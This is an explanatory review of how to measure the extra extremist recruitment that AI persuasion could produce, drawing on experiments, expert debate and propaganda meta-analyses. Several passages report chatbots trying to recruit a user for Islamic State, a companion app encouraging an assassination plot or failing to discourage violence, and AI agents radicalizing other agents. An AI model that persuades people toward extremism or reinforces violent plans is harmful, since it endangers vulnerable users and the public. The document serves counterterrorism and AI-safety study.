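# How much AI persuasion adds to extremist recruitment, and how to measure it

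## What marginal persuasive uplift means

Extremist recruitment is how movements that practise or promote political violence gain members and helpers. Much of it happens through sermons, pamphlets, videos, group chats, and long private exchanges between a recruiter and someone who has shown an interest. Chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) can hold such exchanges with many people at once, and AI companies have begun to treat persuasion as a possible danger. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory warning threshold that Google DeepMind has set for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in severely harmful ways.

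Marginal persuasive uplift is how much AI persuasion changes recruitment, compared with what the same recruiters would have achieved without it. If a group signs up 130 people with a chatbot and 20 of them would have joined anyway, the uplift is 110 people.

### Believing and joining

Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, describe radicalization as developing attitudes that support violence in the name of a cause and, for fewer than 1% of the people who hold such attitudes, carrying out that violence. Most researchers now distinguish cognitive radicalization, which is coming to support violence for a cause, from behavioural radicalization, which is taking part in such violence or in a group that practises it. *Conspiratorial misogyny and the radicalization continuum* describes the dispute over whether belief alone should count as radicalization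 as largely unresolved, and cites Neumann, who calls it the field's "principal conceptual fault line".

The psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko represent the distinction between opinion and action as two pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people who sympathize with violence, through people who justify it, to a small number who feel a personal moral duty to act. The action pyramid sorts people by what they do, from legal activism up to terrorism. Everyone has a place on both, and the model doesn't assume that moving up one leads to moving up the other, so a person can be near the top for opinion and at the bottom for action. Wolfowicz and colleagues point out that radical beliefs probably lie behind almost all political violence, yet almost nobody with radical beliefs becomes violent. If a chatbot persuaded 1,000 people to support violence, that ratio would imply fewer than ten violent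 actors, assuming the new supporters were as committed as existing ones.

Recruitment means joining an extremist group or acting on its behalf, as distinct from agreeing with it. *Contextualizing involvement in terrorist violence by considering non-significant findings* lists fundraising, spreading propaganda and bringing in new members among the things radicalized people do. Somebody who does these things for a violent group is a recruit even if he never takes part in violence. The 1% figure covers only violence, so it is not a recruitment rate, and the share of sympathizers who help in some lesser way may be a good deal higher.

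### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010) defines a persuasive communication as a message from a sender who has at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. The definition excludes payment and coercion, so persuasive uplift does not include any help AI might give a recruiter in offering wages or threatening a family.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two methods of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the listener free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses the listener's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation. These labels describe how a message works on someone, not whether it succeeds, so a manipulative message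 that convinces nobody is still manipulative. Measuring a change of mind also doesn't reveal which method produced it. The paper calls its outcome "persuasive" efficacy because participants may have responded to honest arguments as well as to manipulation.

Efficacy is how much an AI's messages change what people believe or do. Propensity is how often the AI attempts persuasion or manipulation, whether or not it works. Akbulut and colleagues measured efficacy from participants' beliefs and decisions, and propensity by counting manipulative cues in the transcripts. They found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. Uplift depends mainly on efficacy, but propensity affects it indirectly, because a model that refuses to persuade wins no recruits, even if it could be persuasive.

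### Compared with what?

People use the word "uplift" loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organization RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, that the UK's AI safety institute has applied it to help for bad actors, and that OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. Despite the name, uplift can also be negative, for example if a clumsy chatbot put off people whom a patient human would have won over.

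*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the risk of openly released AI models should be judged against technologies that already exist. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines "harmful capability uplift" as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Both approaches need a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the AI. Researchers can't observe the same person both with and without exposure to the chatbot, so they have to estimate the counterfactual from other people.

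Researchers randomly assign participants either to a treatment group, which talks to the AI, or to a control group, which gets whatever the researchers want to compare the AI with. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the treatment if it is larger than chance would produce. Without random assignment, a study would compare people who sought out an extremist chatbot with people who did not, and those who sought it out were presumably more sympathetic to extremism to begin with.

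Measured uplift can vary greatly with what the control group receives, so one experiment can produce both a large and a modest estimate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had British participants rate their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, hold a text conversation, and rate it again. The AI in their first study shifted opinion by about 12.9 percentage points compared with a control group that chatted about a non-political subject. Its lead was 8.2 points over ordinary members of the public acting as persuaders, and 4.6 points over elite competitive debaters.

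Static propaganda is another baseline. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared conversations with a 200-word persuasive message that participants read. Conversation was more persuasive by 2.94 points with one model and 3.60 with another (41% and 52% more), so the message alone had an effect of about 7 points. An AI also wrote the message, so the comparison measures what conversation adds, not what AI adds over a human propagandist's pamphlet.

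The right baseline depends on the person. It is no contact for someone the group would never have reached, and a human recruiter for someone a recruiter would have talked to anyway. A real campaign reaches both kinds of people, along with many who would otherwise have seen only the group's videos. A control condition without AI is also getting harder to find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines and online content now contain so much AI that a control group with internet access may be using it too.

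### Counting the added recruits

The two main counterfactuals, a human conversation and no conversation, fit into one formula:

added recruits = C_h × (q_AI − q_h) + (C_AI − C_h) × (q_AI − q_0)

C_h is the number of recruiting conversations a group would hold without AI, and C_AI is the number it holds with AI. q_AI is a person's chance of joining after a conversation with an AI, q_h is the chance after one with a human recruiter, and q_0 is the chance after no conversation. q_0 can cover people who would have seen the group's propaganda anyway, in which case it includes any effect the propaganda has by itself.

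The replacement effect, C_h × (q_AI − q_h), is the gain from AI doing better than a human in conversations that would have taken place anyway. The volume effect, (C_AI − C_h) × (q_AI − q_0), is the gain from conversations that would not have taken place without AI.

In an invented example, a group's recruiters can hold 1,000 conversations, and AI raises that to 10,000. The chance of joining is 0.1% with no conversation, 1.1% after talking to a human and 1.3% after talking to the AI. Replacing the human recruiters with AI adds 1,000 × (1.3% − 1.1%) = 2 recruits, and the extra conversations add 9,000 × (1.3% − 0.1%) = 108, for a total of 110. Counting recruits among the same 10,000 people gives the same result. Without AI, 11 of the 1,000 who talk to a recruiter join, as do 9 of the other 9,000, for a total of 20. With AI, 130 join, which is 110 more.

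Changing one invented number at a time shows how much hangs on each:

| Invented case | Replacement effect | Volume effect | Added recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 | 108 | 110 |
| AI holds only 1,000 conversations | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AI persuades less well than a human (q_AI = 0.9%) | −2 | 72 | 70 |
| The 9,000 extra people are hard to move (0.2% join after an AI conversation) | 2 | 9 | 11 |

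Whether an AI is more or less persuasive than human recruiters therefore doesn't determine whether it adds many recruits or almost none. The last row matters because the simple formula uses the same q_AI for everyone, but human recruiters pick their targets, and the people they had no time for may be the least likely to join. The formula also assumes that AI takes over every human conversation. A group that kept its human recruiters on the most promising contacts and gave the chatbot the rest would have no replacement effect.

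*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also splits risk into parts this way. It sets a baseline for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimates separately how much AI raises each factor, such as the chance that a given tactic succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a single ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it. Ratios are easy to compare between studies, but they depend on which outcome is measured. In the invented example, the ratio is 6.5 for total recruits (130 against 20) and only about 1.2 for a single conversation (1.3% against 1.1%). Ratios also omit absolute numbers, so a fivefold rise could mean going from one recruit to five or from 1,000 to 5,000.

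### The persuasion rate

Experiments often report how a whole group behaved, including members who never saw the message and members who needed no persuading. DellaVigna and Gentzkow correct for both with a measure they call the persuasion rate:

persuasion rate = (y_T − y_C)/(e_T − e_C) × 1/(1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who show the behaviour being measured, e_T and e_C are the shares of each group who receive the message, and y_0 is the share who would show the behaviour with no message. If a message converts a fixed fraction f of the people who receive it and are not yet persuaded, then a group with exposure e will show the behaviour at a rate of y_0 + e × f × (1 − y_0). Subtracting the control group's rate from the treatment group's and solving for f gives the formula. Researchers who cannot observe y_0 usually use y_C instead.

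One of their cases is a 1998 experiment with door-to-door canvassing in New Haven. Turnout was 47.2% among voters assigned to a visit and 44.8% among the rest, but canvassers reached only 27.9% of the first group:

(0.472 − 0.448)/0.279 × 1/(1 − 0.448) = 0.156

A difference of 2.4 points thus becomes a persuasion rate of 15.6%. Almost nobody joins an extremist group unprompted, so for recruitment 1 − y_0 is close to 1 and the correction for people already persuaded hardly matters. The correction for exposure matters a great deal, because a campaign that appears to have little effect across a whole population may have worked quite well on the few who read it.

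DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the rate is an average and will vary with the message, the sender and the audience. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, raise a more technical objection. Researchers want to know what share of the people who would not have acted without a message do act after receiving it. The formula gives exactly that share if everyone receives the message as the lottery assigned it and the message dissuades nobody from acting. When people choose whether to listen, the listeners may differ from everyone else, and the result may not describe any real group. It can even exceed 100% when y_C is used in place of y_0. The objection applies with some force to people who agree to a long talk with a recruiter, because they have chosen to listen.

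### Reading effect sizes

A percentage point can be a difference between two percentages or between two scores on a scale from 0 to 100. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI beat members of the public by 8.2 points on an agreement scale, which does not mean that eight more people in every hundred changed sides.

Other studies report a standardized effect, written g, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual scores are. Reviewers like it because it lets them combine studies that used different questionnaires, but a g of 0.3, for example, doesn't show how many people did anything. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports effects both in standard deviations and in percentage points. One openly persuasive chatbot conversation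 about a universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. This was about half a point on a five-point scale, or 21 percentage points when answers to one question were recoded as votes for or against. The effect was 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point, for eight weeks with a chatbot that slipped in arguments only when the subject came up.

Velez and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7 around that one-point estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. Because this interval includes zero, the treatment may have had no effect, but the data don't establish that, since an effect of three points would also fit them. The invented gap of 0.2 points between the AI and the human recruiter would be too small to detect with an interval that wide.

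## The main views of how much AI adds

The formula for added recruits depends on how many more conversations AI would make possible and how likely people are to join after each kind of contact. Nobody knows these numbers for a real extremist group, so writers on the subject argue from psychology, past cases, the history of terrorism and tests of chatbots. Some expect AI to add a great many recruits, some expect it to add few, and others think existing tests are not enough to settle the question.

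In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Baele outlines an alarming and a reassuring diagnosis of extremists' use of AI, and admits to exaggerating both to sharpen the contrast. Published views are more hedged than either. The reassuring diagnosis also relies on regulation, company safeguards and AI that detects extremist content, whereas the most serious doubts about AI recruiters concern how people come to join extremist groups.

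### Why the effect could be large

The early warnings were about AI-generated text. In 2020 Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, in work commissioned by OpenAI, showed that the company's GPT-3 model could easily generate extremist content. Two years later, as Baele recounts, the developer Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on three years of posts from a notoriously racist 4chan board and set a bot to post there. The bot posted tens of thousands of messages, and regular users took a long time to work out why the board had become so busy. Baele thought the real power of such models was that they let extremists make more propaganda, faster and with fewer skilled people.

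Cheaper propaganda won't add many recruits if propaganda by itself recruits hardly anyone, so people who expect AI to have a large effect now mostly point to conversation. They assume that personal attention wins over people whom pamphlets and videos do not, and that a shortage of recruiters has so far limited how many people get it. They also assume that a chatbot can gain someone's trust through conversation, at almost no cost per person. Many add that software can pick out the few people who are open to recruitment.

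*Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (Kunst, Obaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the path to violence as a psychological process with four stages, which are exposure, reinforcement, group integration and, for a few people, violent action. People can move back and forth between stages or leave altogether. Kunst and colleagues call the scheme a hypothetical guide, not a fixed causal chain.

Exposure begins when a recommender system, the software that chooses what a social media user sees next, shows someone an angry or frightening post. When the user lingers on it, the system shows them more of the same. Repetition makes the message more persuasive, because people tend to like what is familiar and believe what they have often heard. The posts need not be extreme at first. An openly extremist post would put the person off, but material just inside what they already accept can gradually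 widen the range of views they will accept. A group can use generative AI to write and translate as much of this material as it likes.

During reinforcement, users end up among people who agree with them. Kunst and colleagues cite a leaked 2016 analysis in which Facebook attributed 64% of all extremist group joins on its platform to its own recommendations. They also point out that we can't tell from this figure how many of those users would have joined without the recommendations, since some might have found the groups by searching. Generative AI could add fake members, using coordinated personas to make a fringe opinion look popular.

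In group integration, some people come to identify so closely with a group that they take its enemies as their own. Kunst and colleagues describe two ways chatbots could cause this. A recruiter could use them to maintain thousands of warm, personal relationships at once, as romance scammers already do. Victims of these scams often rate AI agents as more trustworthy and empathetic than human operators, according to Kunst and colleagues. Alternatively, with no recruiter involved, a lonely person could confide in an ordinary companion app that agrees with everything. The second case counts as recruitment only if the person then joins a group or acts for one. Even then, violence may need a trigger, such as an attack on the group, a leader's call to action or a personal crisis.

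Radicalization theorists have generally assumed that social influence must come from a person. Kunst and colleagues think that software will soon be able to provide the validation and certainty that people get from belonging to a group. If so, recruiters' working hours would no longer limit how many people get personal attention, and the volume effect could be very large.

Some of the firmest evidence in their framework, however, concerns recommender systems and online echo chambers, which existed before recruiters had chatbots and so belong to the baseline. Their influence is also disputed. One study with automated test accounts found that YouTube's recommendations did not, on average, push users towards extremes. Experiments that gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months did not significantly reduce their political polarization.

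Kunst and colleagues reply that violent extremism is a "tail phenomenon", which happens to a few unusual people and barely affects averages. A trial could easily miss such people. If one person in 10,000 were susceptible, a trial with 5,000 random participants would have a 61% chance of including none of them, and would then find no effect even if the AI could recruit every susceptible person it met. But the trial would also find no effect if nobody were susceptible, so the reply explains how the theory could survive a null result without providing evidence for it. In the University of Copenhagen's *Artificial intelligence may accelerate the path to radicalisation* (2026), Obaidi says that AI does not create radicalization "out of the blue" but amplifies known mechanisms in people already at risk. This narrows the group in which to look for an effect but doesn't establish how large the effect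 is.

Kenneth Yeo argues in *When AI Agents Recruit*, an article from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, that AI agents could go looking for people to recruit, whereas a companion chatbot has to wait for someone to open the app. Agents can plan a task, use online tools and divide the work among sub-agents. One of Yeo's examples of a human recruiter is Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member of Islamic State who built up a following on Facebook and Telegram in 2015 and 2016. Wanndy wrote informally, earned his followers' trust and reportedly helped radicalize people involved in an attack on a bar in Selangor. This kind of recruitment takes a lot of labour, and a movement cannot easily scale it up.

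Yeo argues that an extremist could use AI agents to find vulnerable people, approach them under invented identities, correspond with them personally and steer them into private groups. He thinks existing models are already persuasive enough, but they would still need to make credible first contact with strangers, which depends on opening and running fake accounts. He therefore wants the law to ban AI agents from making unsolicited contact with people. He concedes that there is no evidence yet of organized efforts to radicalize people with chatbots, and that agents may change the scale of recruitment more than the process.

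Yeo's prediction is mainly about the number of conversations, but his point about targeting matters just as much. In the invented example, the volume effect fell from 108 recruits to 9 when the additional people were hard to persuade. Agents that sought out receptive people would avoid much of that drop.

Chatbots might also help recruiters without persuading anybody to join. Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues (2026), in *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI*, expect chatbots to groom many sympathizers and leave only the final vetting to human recruiters. Hall (2025), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, his annual report as the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, mentions a similar theory that chatbots could give people questionnaires and pass on those who seem suitable. The simple formula has no term for this, because the gain comes from making human recruiters more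 successful. If screening doubled the recruiters' success rate in the invented example, from 1.1% to 2.2%, their 1,000 conversations would bring in 22 people instead of 11. The net gain would be smaller if the people the chatbot picked were also the most likely to join unprompted.

Jonathan Hall also tried chatbots himself on Character.ai, an app where people create AI characters and talk to them. One character, which its maker had described as a senior Islamic State commander, glorified Islamic State and tried to recruit him, as Allen recounts in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (2025). Hall then briefly set up his own Osama bin Laden character, which expressed extremist beliefs just as readily.

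In his report, Hall lists what could make chatbot characters good at radicalizing people. They are patient, friendly and always available, and unlike a noisy message board they attend to one person. Someone lonely and already drawn to extreme answers might hear nothing to the contrary. But Hall also says that what a chatbot writes depends overwhelmingly on what the user asks, and that his bin Laden chatbot would have given him a recipe for lemon sponge if he had asked for one. He knew of no chatbot designed for terrorist radicalization. He calls chatbot radicalization the most difficult problem largely for legal reasons, because a private conversation between a person and a machine generally involves no terrorism offence, whatever the machine writes.

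Some writers worry more about radicalization that nobody planned. *The Radicalization (and Counter-radicalization) Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), treats this as the more likely danger and cites the man whose companion chatbot encouraged his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. An article from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) describes it as rare but perhaps the more likely problem in the near term.

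ICCT also calls terrorism "a numbers game" and argues that Islamic State would find AI well worth the effort even if it led to only a handful of extra plots or attacks a year. People who describe a large effect may therefore mean either many recruits or a few who do great harm.

### Why the effect could be small

The security researchers Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin make the sceptical case in the May 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. They ask what generative AI lets terrorists do that they could not do before. They grant that it makes propaganda faster and cheaper to produce, and that the tools are free or nearly free for anyone with internet access, but they find limited evidence that it fundamentally changes terrorism. They consider it conceivable that chatbots could radicalize people, but say nobody has shown how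 to automate a process as messy as radicalization.

Glazzard and colleagues describe becoming a terrorist as a "human-centric, socially embedded" process. Technology can help it along by exposing susceptible people to extremist influences, but it rarely causes the change by itself. They also draw on mass media research, which has largely abandoned an old theory that a message works like an injection, with much the same effect on everyone who receives it. People ignore many messages, judge the rest by what they already believe and interpret them through their social circle. Glazzard and colleagues think that precise targeting does not overcome these obstacles, and they call the fear of mass persuasion through targeted social media messages "drastically overblown".

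AI might even make recruitment harder. Anyone can now mass-produce content, including governments that want to discourage terrorism, but people have no more attention to give it than before. Terrorist material would have to compete with much more AI-generated material from others. It might also seem fake to its audience. Jihadists in particular value established religious authority, so a movement that used AI to produce its messages could lose standing with its own supporters.

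The CTC Sentinel article also says that terrorists' use of generative AI has so far been low in stakes and limited in scale. Kunst and colleagues instead see the same developments as a move from experiments to systematic use, citing AI newsreaders in Islamic State bulletins and al-Qaeda workshops on language models. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a group can use AI every day without gaining any recruits from it.

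Not all of the sceptical arguments apply to chatbots. Research on media effects is mostly about messages sent to people who may not be paying attention, whereas someone who has chosen to talk to a chatbot for weeks is. In trials of AI persuasion, conversations have moved opinions more than static messages did. Scarce attention limits how many such conversations start, but it matters less once they have begun.

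"Fundamentally" is also a high bar. If a group used AI to recruit 30% more people by familiar methods, that would be a sizeable uplift, but it would not make the group a new kind of group. Limited evidence of an effect also doesn't show that the effect is small. Glazzard and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can reliably measure how fast people radicalize, because there is no agreement on what radicalization is or when it starts, and little data that follow people over time.

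Their historical argument is stronger for weapons than for recruitment. Political leaders warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and then of terrorist cyber-attacks, while terrorists used knives and vehicles. But recruitment is a form of communication, and according to the same account, terrorists adopted newspapers, television and social media early.

Another objection is that a newcomer to a violent group needs the trust of a member, often a friend or relative, and an opportunity to join or act. If a lack of trust or opportunity is what limits recruitment, even chatbots that were excellent persuaders would not increase it. Cosgrove and colleagues, who expect extremist chatbots to have a considerable effect, nevertheless write that joining a terror group and acting for it often requires encouragement from another person.

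The strength of this objection depends on what limits recruitment. Suppose 200 people want to join a group that can vet and absorb only 20 a year. If AI doubles the number of willing people to 400, the group still gains only 20 members. Now suppose the group would accept anyone, but each willing person has a one-in-ten chance of ever meeting a member. Then 200 willing people yield 20 recruits and 400 yield 40, so persuasion still doubles recruitment even though nine in ten willing people never join. The objection therefore holds only if the group's capacity is fixed, or nearly so, and showing that social ties matter isn't enough to establish that.

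Kunst and colleagues would answer that chatbots can themselves supply some of the trust and companionship. The objection is also weaker for people who act in a group's name without meeting its members, because they don't need to be accepted into the group.

In the GNET article that describes Hall's experiment, Allen questions the evidence for terrorist chatbots more than the idea of them. The Islamic State character seems to have been somebody's satire or provocation, not a working recruitment tool. Hall had also suggested that the popularity of "sex-chatbots" was a warning about terrorist ones, but Allen finds it unclear what Hall meant by the term and considers the inference a leap. Allen talked to several characters on the same app. One that imitated the fascist philosopher Julius Evola directed him to an Australian neo-Nazi group. Another, whose name played on the Christchurch mosque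 attacker's, claimed to be a thermal camera from the future.

Allen notes that a user has to seek out such a character and then follow its lead. Hall, an expert, sought it out to see what it would do. His test is evidence of propensity, because the chatbot tried to recruit him. It doesn't measure efficacy, and it includes no human recruiter for comparison.

Allen sees "much merit" in Hall's warnings and offers what he considers better grounds for them, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, chatbots that criminals built for their own purposes. Terrorist organizations could probably build their own. He concludes that terrorist chatbots are technically feasible but not yet a widespread threat, and he is unsure whether they could survive takedowns by platforms and the authorities.

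### Why existing tests may not settle it

Someone could accept all of this evidence and still not predict either a large or a small effect. The usual tests measure what people say they think after talking to an AI, or what an AI writes when someone poses as an extremist, rather than how many people join extremist groups. Estimating recruitment from either result requires assuming a conversion rate that nobody has measured.

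Kunst and colleagues provide much of the support for this position, because they separate evidence from conjecture at each of the first three stages. They consider it established that language models can write persuasive content, but say its effect on radicalization to violence needs further testing. Scammers have shown that chatbots can sustain intimate relationships, but direct evidence from extremist recruitment is lacking. The evidence that companion chatbots steer people towards violence over long periods is mainly anecdotal. Swarms of AI personas that fake a consensus are technically possible, but nobody has tested them directly.

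In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), AI agents tried to persuade other AI agents. Compared with agents in a control condition, the targets came to rate their beliefs as more important, committed more money and time to them, and became more willing to go to war. Support for violent protest at first fell in both conditions, and persuasion produced a small increase relative to the control only after about ten turns. The experiment has a control condition, and some of its outcomes concern action as well as opinion. But an AI agent gives up nothing when it pledges money or volunteers for a war, and the experiment can't show whether people would do the same.

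*Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* reports a simulation on a commercial companion app, with seven ideological profiles for the user and three personality types for the companion. In 28% of the interactions, the conversation reached explicit violence and the chatbot did not actively discourage it. The chatbot gave the strongest reinforcement to Islamist profiles and to accelerationist ones, whose adherents want to hasten society's collapse. It most often calmed incel and far-right profiles. The results are useful for judging the app's safeguards, but the 28% is not a recruitment rate, because the simulation involved no real potential recruits. It also did not compare the chatbot with a human confidant or with no confidant at all.

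Trials with human participants come closer, but many concern ordinary politics. Participants in the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, risked nothing by changing their answers, whereas people who join a violent group can lose their freedom, families and lives.

This caution can go too far, because indirect evidence may still narrow the range of plausible answers. For instance, if the models available to extremists refused every recruiting task, those models could not serve as recruiters, however persuasive they were. Governments also don't have to wait for a precise estimate before they act. According to another GNET article, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not prove a single causal pathway from chatbots to radicalization, but it is strong enough to expose a gap in detection that counterterrorism officials cannot ignore.

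### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about timing. Glazzard and colleagues judge generative AI largely by what terrorists had done with it by the spring of 2026, while Yeo writes about agents that no extremist group is known to have deployed. Both could be right. The remaining disagreement comes down to six questions:

1. How far do extremist messages of any kind recruit people? If propaganda and recruiting conversations rarely change anyone's course, better ones can add little. If they have a strong effect on a very small number of people, an average will hide it.

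2. Does AI persuade better than a human recruiter, or only more cheaply? Only the replacement effect depends on the comparison with a human.

3. What do deception and personalization add? Yeo and Kunst and colleagues expect a lot from invented identities and messages that fit one person's grievances. Glazzard and colleagues doubt that precise targeting adds much, and expect some audiences to reject material that seems inauthentic.

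4. How often does a changed opinion lead to action? The people whom an AI wins over may be as likely to act as those who come to extremism through friends, or they may agree with the cause and stay at home.

5. How many people could an AI recruiter reach whom human recruiters would have missed, and how receptive would they be? The answer depends on whether AI agents can make first contact, whether platforms stop them and whether people keep talking.

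6. Can anyone measure the difference? A researcher cannot try to recruit people into a violent group to see how many join, so any experiment has to use a stand-in outcome. The dispute is over which harmless outcomes, if any, resemble joining closely enough for their results to carry over.

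## What exposure to extremist messages does to attitudes

Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022) searched for every quantitative study up to August 2020 that related people's media use to their support for political violence or their involvement in it. They wrote the resulting review, *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of research on social policy. From nearly 48,000 search results they kept 53 studies, 4 experimental and 49 observational, and they judged most of these to be of low quality.

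In the experiments, people who saw a supposedly radicalizing message were barely more supportive of violence afterward than people who saw something neutral. But in the observational studies, mostly surveys, people who reported seeing radical material online were noticeably more radical than people who did not.

### Experiments with propaganda

Across 12 samples with 3,196 participants, exposure had an average effect on support for violence of g = 0.08 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.19). The true average could therefore be zero, a slight fall, or a rise of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. The estimate was 0.13 (0.01 to 0.25) among people high in trait aggression, a lasting tendency to react aggressively, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

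Only one of the four experiments used real extremist propaganda, which was a video. In the other three, participants read political messages with violent or neutral wording, read favourable or unfavourable news stories, or watched clips of action films and political protests.

The average also combines two different results: an effect of 0.19 in eight of the samples and −0.10 in the other four. Wolfowicz and colleagues attribute the difference to how they calculated the effects. They could use plain averages for the first group but had to derive the second group's effects from regression models, and they suspect that the regression results lower the overall figure. But the two groups of participants also saw different material. Judging by the methods that the review lists for each experiment, the eight samples come from the films and the news stories, while the propaganda video is among the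 other four, so the 0.19 may reflect the effect of action films more than that of Islamic State propaganda.

In *Is Extreme in the Eye of the Beholder?*, Shortland, Nader and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of a real extremist video. They randomly assigned 1,112 Americans aged 18 to 26, most of them men, to eight conditions. A control group saw no video. Other participants watched an Islamic State fighter talk for six minutes about attacks in Canada, either with no reply or with a page of counter-argument before or after the video. Everyone then answered 24 questions designed to measure a "militant extremist mindset".

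The video had no consistent effect. People who watched it without a counter-argument at first seemed to score lower than the control group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded one unusual participant. Aggressive people had more extreme scores in every version of the analysis, but there was no clear sign that the video affected them more than it affected others.

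This result supports only limited conclusions. With about 139 people in each condition, a comparison between two conditions could reliably detect only effects of about a third of a standard deviation or larger. Eight of the 24 questions were about God, heaven or a divine power, and a short video is unlikely to change those beliefs. Shortland and colleagues also left out direct violence for ethical reasons, and they concede that their version may have been too weak to have an effect. More than half of the participants were Christians, who were not Islamic State's intended audience. Research such as *Studying the Impact of ISIS Propaganda Campaigns*, which tracks Twitter users who came across the group's messages, studies people closer to that audience.

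In an earlier study by the same group, Shortland, Nader and colleagues (2021) expected extremist propaganda to make people more aggressive, especially those who were already aggressive. Instead, *The Interaction of Extremist Propaganda and Anger as Predictors of Violent Responses* reports that participants with low or medium trait aggression became more pro-social after seeing it, while highly aggressive participants did not change. The researchers discuss theories about how reminders of death affect people, but propaganda may simply repel most people outside its intended audience. The study looked at how participants completed an ambiguous story, which measures general aggression rather than support for a cause, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

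An experiment would need about 4,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08. The four experiments in the Campbell review had fewer participants than that combined.

### What a small shift could do at the extreme

An effect of 0.08 is negligible for an average person. But recruiters are interested in unusual people, and a small shift in the average can change the number of people at the extreme by a larger proportion.

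Suppose that support for political violence follows a normal distribution and that the top 1% of people are extreme enough to worry about. The threshold for that group is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If a message raises everyone's support by 0.08 standard deviations, the threshold is only 2.25 standard deviations above the new average, and 1.23% of people are beyond it, nearly a quarter more than before. The same shift would increase a rarer group by a larger proportion, so a group that started as one person in 10,000 would grow by about 37%.

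The result depends heavily on whose attitudes change. In the last two rows of this table, the average shift is still 0.08, but only some people's attitudes change.

| Assumed change in attitudes | Share above the 1% threshold |
|---|---|
| Everyone moves by −0.03 (lower end of the interval) | 0.92% |
| Nobody moves | 1.00% |
| Everyone moves by 0.08 | 1.23% |
| Everyone moves by 0.19 (upper end of the interval) | 1.63% |
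| A random 4% of people move by 2, the rest not at all | 2.45% |
| People below the average move by 0.16, the rest not at all | 1.00% |

The same average shift in attitudes could mean that the extreme group more than doubles or that it doesn't grow at all, and experiments that report only averages can't show which. If propaganda mostly makes people who strongly reject violence reject it less strongly, it produces no new extremists. If it strongly affects a few people, as Kunst and colleagues suspect, the simple calculation understates the danger because it assumes everyone shifts equally.

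The assumption that attitudes follow a bell curve is doubtful too. Most people reject political violence outright, so their answers bunch at the low end of the scale, and we know little about how answers are distributed at the high end. Someone whom a video has just pushed past the threshold for extreme views may not resemble someone who has held them for years. The video's effect may be gone by the next morning. Even if it lasts, the calculation estimates the number of people with extreme attitudes, not the number of recruits.

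If AI doubled a message's effect from 0.08 to 0.16, the share above the threshold would rise from 1.23% to 1.51%, or 28 more people for every 10,000 who saw it. A group could get a similar increase by showing the original message to roughly twice as many people.

### Why the surveys show a stronger link

The surveys in the Campbell review report correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Support for violence had almost no correlation with watching television (0.01) or time spent online (0.05). It correlated more strongly with coming across radical content online (0.24) and with looking for it or engaging with it (0.22). For violent behaviour, the correlations with these two kinds of exposure were 0.23 and 0.28, close to those for low self-control (0.28) and radical attitudes (0.30).

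If half the population had seen such material, a correlation of 0.24 would correspond to a g of about 0.5, six times the experimental estimate. Real propaganda, which people see repeatedly over months, may be that much more powerful than a clip in a laboratory. Alternatively, people who already support violence may look for material that agrees with them.

Selection of this kind can produce the whole correlation without any persuasion. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 100 support political violence, and suppose that nothing they see changes their minds. If 40 of the supporters look at extremist material, and 90 of the other 900 people do so out of curiosity, the correlation between viewing and support is 0.27. A survey that measured both on the same day would show a link as strong as those in the review.

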